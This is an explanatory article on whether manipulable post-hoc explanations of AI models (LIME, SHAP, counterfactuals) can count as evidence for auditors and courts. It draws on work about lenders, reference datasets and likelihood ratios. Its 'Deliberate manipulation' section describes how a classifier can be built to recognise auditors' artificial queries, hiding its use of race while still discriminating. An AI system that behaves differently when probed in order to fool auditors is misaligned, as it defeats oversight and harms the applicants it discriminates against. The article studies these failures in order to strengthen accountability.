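# Whether manipulable explanations of AI systems can serve as audit and regulatory evidence

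## Explanations, audits and what makes something evidence

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced a particular output, such as a bank's model refusing a loan or a risk score placing a defendant in a high-risk group. Most explanations come from a second piece of software, which is usually run by the company that runs the model. An explanation is manipulable when the company can change it without changing how the model produces its outputs, for example by adjusting a setting or switching to another explanation method. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists and lawyers have disagreed over whether regulators, courts and auditors can rely on such explanations as evidence about the model.

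The usual illustration is a loan. A lender's model takes in an application (income, debts, years in the current job, postcode and perhaps several dozen other entries) and returns a score, and the lender refuses everyone whose score falls below a cut-off. The decision can be written as a function f, with f(x) = 1 when an applicant with entries x gets the loan and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The lender is the provider, the party that controls the model and supplies the explanation. The applicant is the decision subject. The auditor is an outside party that checks the model, such as a regulator, a court's expert or an independent assessor. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) divides the roles in much the same way, and adds that the explanation may go to either the applicant or an examiner acting for the applicant.

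An audit is a systematic check of a system against predetermined criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors from third-party auditors. The audited company hires external auditors under a contract that typically sets the scope of their work. Third-party auditors are regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company does not hire.

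### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. Suppose the lender used three rules: refuse if debts exceed half of income, refuse if the applicant missed two payments in the past year, otherwise grant. An applicant could work out the answer with a pencil, and an auditor could see at once that race is not among the inputs. (Whether one of the inputs stands in for race is a further question, and an easier one to ask when the inputs are in plain view.)

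Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this sort. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. Rudin holds that this is typical of data in neat columns with meaningful headings, the kind a lender has. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, but assume that the most accurate models on large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret.

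A model is a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. For such a model, the provider can offer only a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Rudin points out that this explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model on every input it would be the model, and the provider wouldn't need the original. Even when the explanation matches the model's answers, it can misstate the reasons for them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. A method that imitates such a model from outside might therefore produce the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", even though race was never an input. Auditors worry more about the opposite error, in which race drives the decisions but doesn't appear in the explanation.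 *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) studies a setting where this can happen, in which a company that has reasons to conceal how its model works lets the auditor only submit queries and see the answers.

### What the common methods compute

The most widely used post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one application, submits them to the model and records the outputs. It then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

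SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction, adds the applicant's entries one at a time, and measures how far each one moves the prediction. That amount can depend on which entries were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debts, its average score is 50, and this applicant scored 20. Income alone would lower the prediction to 40, and debts alone would lower it to 45. If income goes first, it accounts for −10 and debts for the remaining −20. If debts go first, they account for −5 and income for −25. SHAP reports the averages, −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debts, which sum to the −30 gap between the applicant's score and the average score. Both methods leave choices to whoever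 runs them (how far the altered copies may differ from the original, which population to average over), which is one reason two explanations of the same refusal can disagree.

A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells them it would have accepted them at £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest one that works, though there are usually several candidates and the smallest is not always the most useful. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they thought counterfactuals could do all of this without disclosing the model's internals.

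Attributions are a weak basis for contesting a decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that a person who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation that a different system built, not the model itself. A counterfactual is better for this purpose because it is a claim about the model's own output for a definite input, but the claim is narrow. If a lender required an income of £45,000 from applicants of one race and £35,000 from everyone else, it could give each refused applicant a true counterfactual about income without mentioning race.

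### Counting outcomes

Explanations of this kind concern one decision at a time. An auditor can also set reasons aside and count who gets loans. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = | P(f(x) = 1, given group A) − P(f(x) = 1, given group B) |

If a lender approves 420 of 600 applicants in group A and 220 of 400 in group B, the approval rates are 70% and 55%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Cen and Alur call the criterion statistical parity and add a tolerance, so that a model complies if the gap is no larger than an agreed figure. With a tolerance of 5 points, this lender fails.

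The explanation is meant to show whether race played a part in a lender's decisions, while the gap measures how differently the groups fare. Evidence about one may be no evidence about the other. A model with no trace of race can still produce a large gap because incomes differ between the groups, and a model that does use race can produce no gap if some other rule happens to offset it.

### When a report supports a claim

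American law sets a low bar for relevance. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, in the text that Indiana University publishes, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. A common way to make this exact is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false)

A report supports a claim only if the report is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of the first probability to the second is then above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the report is irrelevant to the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives an example using blood types. When the culprit's blood type matches the accused's, the ratio is 2 if half of the suspect population has that type and 4 if only a quarter does.

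The likelihood ratio also determines how much the report should change a reader's confidence in a claim. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Legal Probabilism*, 2021).

In the lender's case, the claim is that its model decides lawfully, without using race, and the report is a feature attribution showing that race played no part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawful lender shows such a report 95% of the time (not 100%, because the method sometimes attributes decisions to race by mistake, as in Rudin's example), and that a discriminating lender, which can try other settings until it likes the result, shows the same report 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.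 An auditor who began with even odds that the lender was lawful now has odds of 1.06 to 1, a probability of about 51%. The report is relevant under Rule 401, but it is very weak evidence because it raises the probability by only about one percentage point.

The 95% contributes little to that result. What matters is how often the discriminating lender can get the clean report:

| Discriminating lender shows a clean report | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the lender is lawful, from an even start |
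|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 66% |
| 10% | 9.50 | 90% |

If the provider is honest and the method is sound, the last row might apply, and the same words on the same form would then be strong evidence. Most of the dispute over explanations is about which row describes real providers.

Auditors would seldom see an unfavourable report, but it would be stronger evidence than a favourable one. On the original figures, a report shows race playing a part 5% of the time for a lawful lender and 10% of the time for a discriminating one. An unfavourable report therefore doubles the odds of discrimination, raising a 50% probability to about 67%.

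Two mistakes are easy to make with these numbers. The first is to conclude that a lender with a clean report is 95% likely to be lawful because 95% of lawful lenders show one. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. The second is to treat many reports from the same lender as independent evidence. Twenty independent clean reports with a ratio of 1.06 each would raise the probability to about 75%. But these reports come from one lender using one method, and if a trick works on the first refusal, it will probably work on the other nineteen. The prosecution made a similar error in the 1960s California trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins, when a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of traits such as beards and moustaches as if they were independent and arrived at 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction.

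Not everyone accepts the likelihood ratio as an account of evidence. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) attacks it from within statistics, partly because its defenders tend to confine it to hypotheses that assign exact probabilities to the data. Most legal scholars do not think about trials in terms of probability at all. The argument about explanations depends only on the least demanding part of the idea, which is that a report cannot settle whether a claim about the system is true if it would look much the same were the claim false.

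That can happen even with an honest lender. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, compare two sets of models that a provider might plausibly be running. The first contains the models that give this applicant the same answer, and the second contains those from the first that would also yield the same explanation. They count the explanation as informative only if the second set is less complex, which means, roughly, that its models are less able to fit random noise. They proved that, by this test, SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. SHAP passes when the trees are shallow, and counterfactuals pass when the model's output cannot change too steeply. An auditor therefore needs some knowledge of the model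 to learn anything from the explanation, such as good grounds to believe that the model is limited in one of these ways.

Likelihood ratios also apply to audits. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test with a false positive rate (how often it fails a lawful lender) and a true positive rate (how often it fails a discriminating one). The true positive rate divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio of a failed audit, so a test that fails 80% of discriminating lenders and 5% of lawful ones has a ratio of 16. They also stress the law's starting presumption. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor must prove the violation and the lender has no incentive to disclose anything. If it presumes non-compliance, the lender must produce evidence, and a report with a ratio of 1.06 will do little to rebut the presumption.

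### Proof, lead and statement

An auditor can use an explanation in different ways, and a low ratio weakens some of them more than others. The most ambitious use is as proof, where the auditor reads that race played no part and concludes that it played none. Everything above about ratios applies fully to this use. American courts are not about to get a special rule for machine output that resembles expert opinion, because the federal committee on evidence rules decided not to advance a proposed Rule 707, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

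An explanation can also serve as a lead that tells the auditor where to look. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This count confirmed that the classifier was exploiting a quirk of the dataset, and it would stand even if LIME's explanation had been a lucky guess. Similarly, a heavy weight on postcode might prompt an auditor to compare similar applicants from different streets. Even a quite unreliable lead can be useful if somebody follows it up. But a lender with something to hide will try not to supply one, so an explanation that shows nothing suspicious gives the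 auditor no reason to stop looking.

Finally, an explanation can be used as a statement for which the provider is liable. Under the hearsay rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a court may refuse to take an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts but still admit it as proof that someone made it. A lender's letter giving low income as the reason for a refusal may be poor evidence that income was the reason, but it is excellent evidence that the lender gave that reason. If the lender's files later show loans to people with the same income and otherwise identical applications, the letter counts against the lender. Legal duties to explain decisions produce statements of this sort. To hold the provider liable, somebody must be able to show that the statement was false without relying on the explanation itself, and the statement must be definite enough to be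 false. "With £45,000 you would have got the loan" is definite enough. "Income contributed −17.5 points" may be correct under one choice of settings and incorrect under another, so a lender that never committed itself to the settings can defend that figure or a different one.

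## When the explainer and the recipient want different things

A programmer whose model misreads X-rays may try LIME, SHAP and a dozen counterfactuals before one helps her find the fault, and nobody minds that she discards the rest. A lender can use the same software in much the same way, trying a dozen explanations for refusing a loan and sending the applicant the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit.

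Bordt and colleagues base their 2022 paper on the distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts. They call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the system to work as well as possible, as in debugging and scientific research. They also include medical decision support, such as when a company that makes skin-cancer software works closely with the doctors who use it, though they grant that medicine is cooperative only "to a degree". In an adversarial context the parties have opposing interests, and their examples are decisions about loans, jobs, university admissions, bail and sentencing. A lender knows that a refused applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to supply one that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

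This matters even if the lender has not broken the law, because lawful lenders also dislike complaints. If lawful and discriminating lenders both choose the blandest explanation available, their letters look alike and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

### The argument in premises

The paper's case against post-hoc explanations comes down to four premises:

1. The provider and the recipient have conflicting interests.
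2. The provider has wide discretion over which explanation the recipient gets.
3. No fact about the model singles out one explanation as correct.
4. A recipient who wants to check an explanation needs access to the model, and with that access could test the model directly and ignore the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanation cannot serve its legal purpose, which is to give people grounds for trusting or contesting a decision, or to help them do better next time.

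The premises depend on one another. Without discretion, the lender would have to send whatever explanation was produced, even an unfavourable one. If only one explanation were correct, a court could penalise the lender for giving any other. And where interests don't conflict, discretion is an advantage, because the provider will use it to look for the most helpful explanation. The next section, "Why a model's decision has many defensible explanations", covers premises 2 and 3, and the one after it, "Whether a recipient can check an explanation", covers premise 4. The remaining question for this section is whether interests conflict often enough, and completely enough, for the argument to hold.

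### How far lenders and applicants disagree

A lender and a refused applicant share some interests, since the lender gains if the applicant pays off debts and comes back as a better risk. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models a bank that decides which refused applicants to advise on how to get approved. The bank gains one unit from each repaid loan and loses one from each default. An applicant who gets advice can follow it, which makes repayment more likely, or can copy the details of somebody the bank approved, which changes only the entries on the form. Each piece of advice describes an application that only just passes, and some applicants share theirs, so advising one person makes cheating easier for others. In many cases the bank did best by withholding advice from most or all refused applicants. Withholding advice closed off honest routes to approval,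 pushed more people towards cheating, and often hurt disadvantaged groups most.

The bank in this model has no prejudice to hide but still gains by keeping applicants uninformed. The degree of conflict also depends on what the applicant is asking. The lender and the applicant want partly the same thing when the question is how to qualify next time, but they want opposite things when it is whether the refusal was discriminatory. The lender usually addresses both questions in one letter.

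Advertising revenue can also give the explainer and the recipient different interests. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) considers providers that sell advertising alongside explanations. If explanations that mention housing or employment earned more, a provider would have a motive to tune its search for explanations to find those first. It might even refuse more people if it assumed that refused applicants click on more advertisements.

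### Four harder cases

Bordt and colleagues assume in a footnote that a system's developer and the organisation using it typically have the same interests, and they treat the two as one party. This assumption can fail when a hospital buys diagnostic software. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, describe a vendor that tunes its tool for accuracy on its own sample of patients, while the hospital cares about the patients it treats, who may differ in age and medical history. Neither side wants missed diagnoses, but a vendor hoping for a sale has little reason to dwell on the difference. After the sale, the hospital's doctors and the vendor may cooperate for years. If a patient then dies, the explanation of a single output can affect who pays. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, adopt the distinction between cooperative and adversarial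 contexts and warn that medical staff, hospitals and device makers could all choose explanations that shift the blame to others. The software and the explanation method may be the same as before, but the setting changes because the vendor has something new to lose when it hands over the explanation.

A bank's risk team and the people who built its model can want different models, even though they work for the same company. Blattner and colleagues describe a lender that scores applicants for average conditions and a regulator that worries about recessions. In their example, a home-equity credit line is a good sign in a strong economy and a warning in a weak one. A cautious risk team may agree with the regulator, while the builders have a motive to play down the recession risk if their bonuses depend on the model going into use. (Outside auditors paid by the company raise a similar problem.)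 Once the regulator asks for the file, though, the builders and the risk team are on the same side, so a frank memo written before anyone expected an inquiry is better evidence than a polished one written afterwards.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. When a developer asks an institute to help find a dangerous flaw, both want to find it. But if the release date depends on the result, the developer also has a reason to prefer a reassuring account of the test, even if it sincerely wants to avoid the danger.

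A public agency doesn't profit from refusing a disability benefit, but it has a budget, a backlog and an interest in winning appeals. When an official tells a claimant which document is missing, both want the claim decided properly. Once the claimant appeals, the agency's lawyers want reasons they can defend. Claimants also can't go to another provider, as Bordt and colleagues note of public administration generally, so a bad reputation threatens the agency less than it would a bank.

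### When explanations work despite a conflict

Blattner and colleagues treat conflict as a quantity. In one of their examples a manager wants job applicants' scores to be as useful as possible, which gives a value U. The employer wants that too, but also dislikes a gap between the sexes, and so maximises

U − λ × (average score of men − average score of women)

If λ is zero, the two want the same thing, and their preferences move apart as λ grows. The employer cannot follow the whole model, but it sees a simple summary of how the model uses a few chosen inputs and can insist on what that summary must look like. If the summary covers college degrees, the employer controls how much a degree counts, but the manager can still mark people down for gaps in their résumés. The scores may then disadvantage women if women have more gaps.

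They tested the approach on credit-bureau data, with a scoring model built from over 500 inputs and more than 200,000 borrowers. An unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The difference fell to 0.9 points when the regulator set requirements on a general-purpose summary, and almost to zero when the summary covered the inputs most closely related to group differences. Requiring the lender to use a simple, transparent model reduced the difference by only 1.0 point, and that model predicted repayment considerably worse.

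This is the strongest evidence against Bordt and colleagues' conclusion, because the explanations were useful even though the lender's and regulator's interests conflicted. But the regulator chose the explanation and received a true summary of the model in use, so the lender had none of the discretion that premise 2 describes. The lender also wanted accuracy, and one that wanted to exclude a group could have used whatever freedom the summary left it. Blattner and colleagues expect the approach to do worse when the conflict is large or the summary is bad at detecting it.

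An explanation can also be wrong when the explainer means well. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, imagine a prisoner asking a court clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he lacked one. The clerk gains nothing by this, but the explanation is probably wrong. Explanation software can also mislead without anyone intending it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes, among the criticisms it tries to answer, a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations of untrained models.

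Günther and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, propose a way to fix explanations that are uninformative even when honest. The developer could add that the model is simple or robust, or give an explanation that holds for a whole neighbourhood of similar cases. Doctors may be able to accept such assurances from a partner they trust. But an applicant who is suing a bank has no more reason to believe its claim that the model is simple than to believe its explanation of the refusal.

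### Reputation and penalties

One objection is that lenders deal with the same regulators for decades, so a reputation for dishonesty would hurt them. Bordt and colleagues accept that people come to trust an expert whose explanations keep passing tests, and that an expert who expects the relationship to last has a reason to keep them accurate. But a loan refusal may be a single exchange, and the applicant may have no sensible way to test the lender's explanation.

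Refused applicants could detect insincere explanations by comparing notes, but they seldom see one another's files. Babic and Cohen give the example of a man whose date turns him down, supposedly because he is under six feet tall. He learns that the reason was insincere only because he discovers a month later that the same person is seeing somebody of five foot eight. Reputation deters the kinds of dishonesty that people discover. *Monetizing Explainable AI* predicts that providers who care little about their long-term reputation will go as far as adding irrelevant but lucrative features to an explanation. Providers with a reputation to protect could still take the milder step of tuning the search towards lucrative features that do matter.

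Fines meet the same difficulty. Suppose that a misleading explanation saves the lender an amount G, that somebody exposes it with probability p, and that exposure costs a fine F and lost business R. Misleading the applicant then pays if

G > p × (F + R)

Suppose, with invented figures, that G is £200,000, F and R total £2 million, and p is 5%. The expected cost is £100,000, so the lender expects to profit. A regulator could reverse that by raising the chance of exposure above 10%, or by raising the fine until F and R total more than £4 million. Chen and colleagues describe a drawback of penalties for applicants who lie to lenders. Somebody must have the power to verify what applicants say, and mistakes in verification punish those who told the truth. Large fines on lenders would have the same drawback.

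A lender can also bring p close to zero without lying, by sending a true counterfactual about income and leaving out race. Goethals and colleagues imagine a bank doing this to hide its preference for one demographic group, and stress that an explanation chosen this way is still technically correct. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) warns that explanations meant to give people feasible next steps can be abused, and argues that explanations should aim at understanding instead.

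An honest lender also has to choose among true statements, and might mention income out of kindness because the applicant can do something about it. To punish a dishonest lender for the same letter, a court would have to establish why that lender chose the statement. A rule that set the method in advance would make a breach easier to prove.

Rewards have a similar weakness. *Tell Me Why* (2025) models experts who report to a supervisor and would ordinarily benefit from withholding their reasoning. The supervisor can get them to share it by credibly committing not to pass on any updated opinion unless the expert has supplied reasons. The experts then report their true conclusions, but not necessarily their true reasons, because any rationale that supports the same conclusion serves them equally well. Likewise, a regulator that rejects unexplained decisions could expect to receive explanations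 but could not count on their accuracy. *Tell Me Why* suggests tying each expert's reward to the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, because later experts can combine their information efficiently with the earlier expert's only if they have the true rationale. This remedy requires a series of experts, so it does not fit the case of a refused loan applicant, who gets one letter from one lender.

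### Human witnesses and managers

People also give self-serving reasons, and courts still listen to witnesses who shade their testimony and managers who find respectable grounds for decisions they made on a hunch. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that human experts are prone to confirmation bias, and that the sciences developed ways to manage it without giving up on expertise. This is a fair defence of using explanations in science, which Bordt and colleagues never attacked, but it relies on other scientists who want to find the errors. A court can't assume that a witness's own side will look for errors, so it lets the other side cross-examine, whereas an applicant given a printed feature attribution has nobody to question.

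Some legal scholars doubt that a stated reason has to be the real one. According to Babic and Cohen, Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank may give any legitimate reason consistent with the data, such as a low credit score, even if it doesn't know why its model rejected the applicant. Mathilde Cohen argues that the law rarely requires decision-makers to state their real motives. Appeal courts, for example, generally review the reasons a judge gave, not the judge's motives. If an explanation only has to justify a decision, the provider's self-interest doesn't invalidate it.

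Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a judge who cites a lack of remorse when giving Black defendants heavy sentences, but never when sentencing white defendants. The reason may be legitimate in every case even though the pattern is discriminatory. A legitimate reason might satisfy someone who asks whether one particular sentence was permissible, but an auditor can learn very little from it about how the judge treats people in general.

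Babic and Cohen think it would be unreasonable to demand that judges disclose their motives, because judges may not know them. They would demand more of algorithms, because anyone can read off the factors that determine a simple model's output. Only interpretable models can meet that demand. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated black box generally has no single true reason for its output that the provider could reveal or conceal.

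## Why a model's decision has many defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues think that even an expert who examined the inner workings of a complicated model would find only different summaries of how it treats an applicant's information, not the single reason that a refused applicant expects when asking for an explanation.

Some questions about a model have right answers, such as whether changing only the applicant's recorded race alters the decision. Many answers can be defended when the question is how much of a refusal to attribute to each input, or which of many true statements to call the reason. Bordt and colleagues compare asking which of two attributions is "more correct" to asking which of two ways of clustering data is more correct. Simple checks can rule out a method whose results don't depend on the model, but many methods pass them.

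A provider can influence an explanation by choosing the explanation algorithm, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference dataset.

### The explanation algorithm

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on Adult-Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model summed the outputs of many small decision trees and was right 87% of the time on new cases. They explained its prediction for one person using LIME, two versions of SHAP, and attributions from DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. The four explanations differed markedly. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE attributed the largest share to capital gains.

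These methods measure different things, so their numbers need not match. Bordt and colleagues argue that a person who asks "why?" therefore gets whichever measurement the provider chose. Disagreement is also common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the inputs in the same order and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Methods can even disagree about whether an input counts for or against the applicant, as *XALIGN* (2026) reports for LIME and two ways of computing SHAP.

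Providers have at least as much choice with counterfactuals. In the German Credit dataset, which has 20 entries per applicant, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Goethals and colleagues ran several counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from the Australian Credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the bank-account entry, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen entries, including sex. A lender could bring any entry into this applicant's explanation by switching algorithms.

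### Parameters and repeat runs

A provider that has chosen an algorithm still has to choose its settings. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies of the application it makes and how quickly it discounts the more distant ones. A counterfactual algorithm needs a measure of distance, which determines whether another £5,000 of income counts as a bigger change than two more years in the same job. DiCE also accepts a list of the entries that its counterfactuals may change. Goethals and colleagues point out that if the lender leaves sensitive entries off that list, the counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination.

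A lender can sometimes get a different explanation just by running SHAP again, because SHAP often fills in the entries it treats as missing with values from a random sample of other people. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the calculation with the same model and the same people, using samples of 100, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. With a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading input differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. The results were more stable on two smaller datasets, where the usual leading input ranked first in about 96% of runs.

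Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error, which can be reduced with larger samples and more computing. It therefore supports the premise less strongly than a disagreement that would remain even with unlimited computing. It still helps a lender that is allowed to choose when to stop rerunning the method. If 30% of runs produce an explanation the lender likes (an invented figure), the chance of getting at least one in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

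### The shape of the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary is the border between the applications it approves and those it refuses. Two models can make the same decision on nearly all real applications and still have quite different boundaries, because real applications cover only a small part of the space of possible ones.

Bordt and colleagues used a diabetes dataset to train a linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether a patient's disease would progress. The models had similar accuracy (71% and 74%) and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. Counterfactuals also differed between models. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression,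 another model built on weighted sums. On a breast-cancer dataset, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 24 datasets, counting only cases where the models gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two SHAP explanations was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. On census income data, the tree-based model's main inputs were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the linear model's were education, sex and age. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have investigated the linear model for sex discrimination but not the tree-based one.

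These results show that a provider can choose an explanation by choosing a model. They don't show that either model has several correct explanations, because the two models are different functions and each explanation may be accurate about its own. Perhaps the linear model really did rely more on sex. (Equally accurate models can also reach opposite decisions about the same person, a problem for the section on levels of access.)

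In one of the 2022 experiments, Bordt and colleagues trained one linear regression on the breast-cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and another on random labels, where it reached 36%. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a plausible-looking explanation is poor evidence that a model learned anything. Both explanations could still be accurate, because SHAP describes what a model does with its inputs, whether or not the model predicts well. Bordt and colleagues also rescaled every set of attributions to the same total size, which would hide any difference in overall strength.

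### The reference dataset

The choice of reference dataset is a better test of the premise, because the provider can change it while leaving the model and the method alone. SHAP measures an applicant against a group of other people. In the version called interventional SHAP, the program fills in a missing entry with values from that reference group, regardless of the applicant's other entries. When a score is a weighted sum of inputs, the attribution has a simple formula:

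attribution of an input = its weight × (applicant's value − reference group's average)

Suppose that a lender's score is income plus area, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and that it refuses anyone who scores below 6. An applicant has 2 for income and 2 for area, so the score is 4. Here are two reference groups the lender could use:

| Reference group's averages | Average score | Income's attribution | Area's attribution |
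|---|---|---|---|
| Income 2, area 6 | 8 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Income 6, area 2 | 8 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

SHAP attributes the refusal entirely to area when it uses the first reference group, and entirely to income when it uses the second. The applicant, the model, the method and the total of −4 are the same in both cases. If area is a proxy for race, a lender that expects a lawsuit will prefer the second group. The lender can also produce any split in between by mixing the groups. If a fraction t of the reference group comes from the first group and the rest from the second, area gets −4t and income gets −4(1 − t).

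Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored below people with equally low incomes, and the second explains why they scored below people from similar areas. Nothing in the model determines which comparison the applicant meant to ask about.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. They compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random, and in the other they chose the ones the model treated most like the declined applicant. Switching between the two versions gave 32% of declined applicants a different leading reason. Replacing the lender's model with the true risk formula behind the simulation did so for only about 7%.

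Their most pronounced case was an applicant with a recent serious late payment who was using 53% of their credit limit. Compared with the random group, late payments added 1.87 to the applicant's risk score and use of credit subtracted 0.07. Compared with the similar group, use of credit added 1.14 and late payments added only 0.61. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so late payments did less to set this applicant apart. The total gap between the applicant and the group was almost identical in the two comparisons (1.76 and 1.75). Sudjianto and Burakov note that SHAP's rule for dividing up the gap does not determine which group to use.

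### Deliberate manipulation

A provider willing to cheat can go beyond choosing among honest settings and build a model that misleads the explanation method. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial cases, many of them unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases and attached it to a classifier that classified defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone. The combined system used race for cases that looked real and an irrelevant, made-up feature for cases that looked artificial. LIME then ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP stopped ranking race first for 84% of them. The version built to fool LIME still gave the same decisions as the original classifier for all real defendants, and the version built to fool SHAP did so for 91%. The method works because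 the provider can change the model's outputs for unrealistic cases without affecting any real person. It also works when a regulator runs LIME or SHAP itself, since the deception is in the model. Unlike a convenient choice of reference group, however, it leaves a detector in the code that an inspector could find.

### Whether the Shapley axioms select one answer

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it has a mathematical claim to be the right method. It rests on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. They are the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

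- The shares add up to the total.
- A player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Players who make the same difference get the same share.
- If two games are added together, each player's shares add up too.

The Shapley value is unique only once somebody has specified the game, which for SHAP means deciding what the model outputs when some entries are missing. Each reference group defines a different game, so both rows of the income-and-area table satisfy all four axioms.

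Besides the reference group, an analyst must choose how SHAP fills in missing inputs. Suppose a model receives race as an input but ignores it and scores people only on income. The average score is 50, the average for the applicant's racial group is 40, and the applicant scores 30. Interventional SHAP gives race 0 and income −20. Conditional SHAP, another version, fills in missing inputs with values typical of people who share the applicant's known inputs. Learning the applicant's race then lowers the expected score from 50 to 40, even though the model never uses race. Race gets −10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so conditional SHAP gives race the average, −5, and income −15. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are certain to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which race and income are not. They conclude that asking which attribution is correct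 usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

For an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses race, 0 is clearly the better answer. So the purpose of an explanation can rule out some choices that the model leaves open. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) develops this argument for the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. A notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and should show where the application fell short. Both aims favour a comparison with people who barely qualified. This is a good reason to reject an arbitrary reference group, but it doesn't determine which group to use, since both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups consisted of people who barely qualified.

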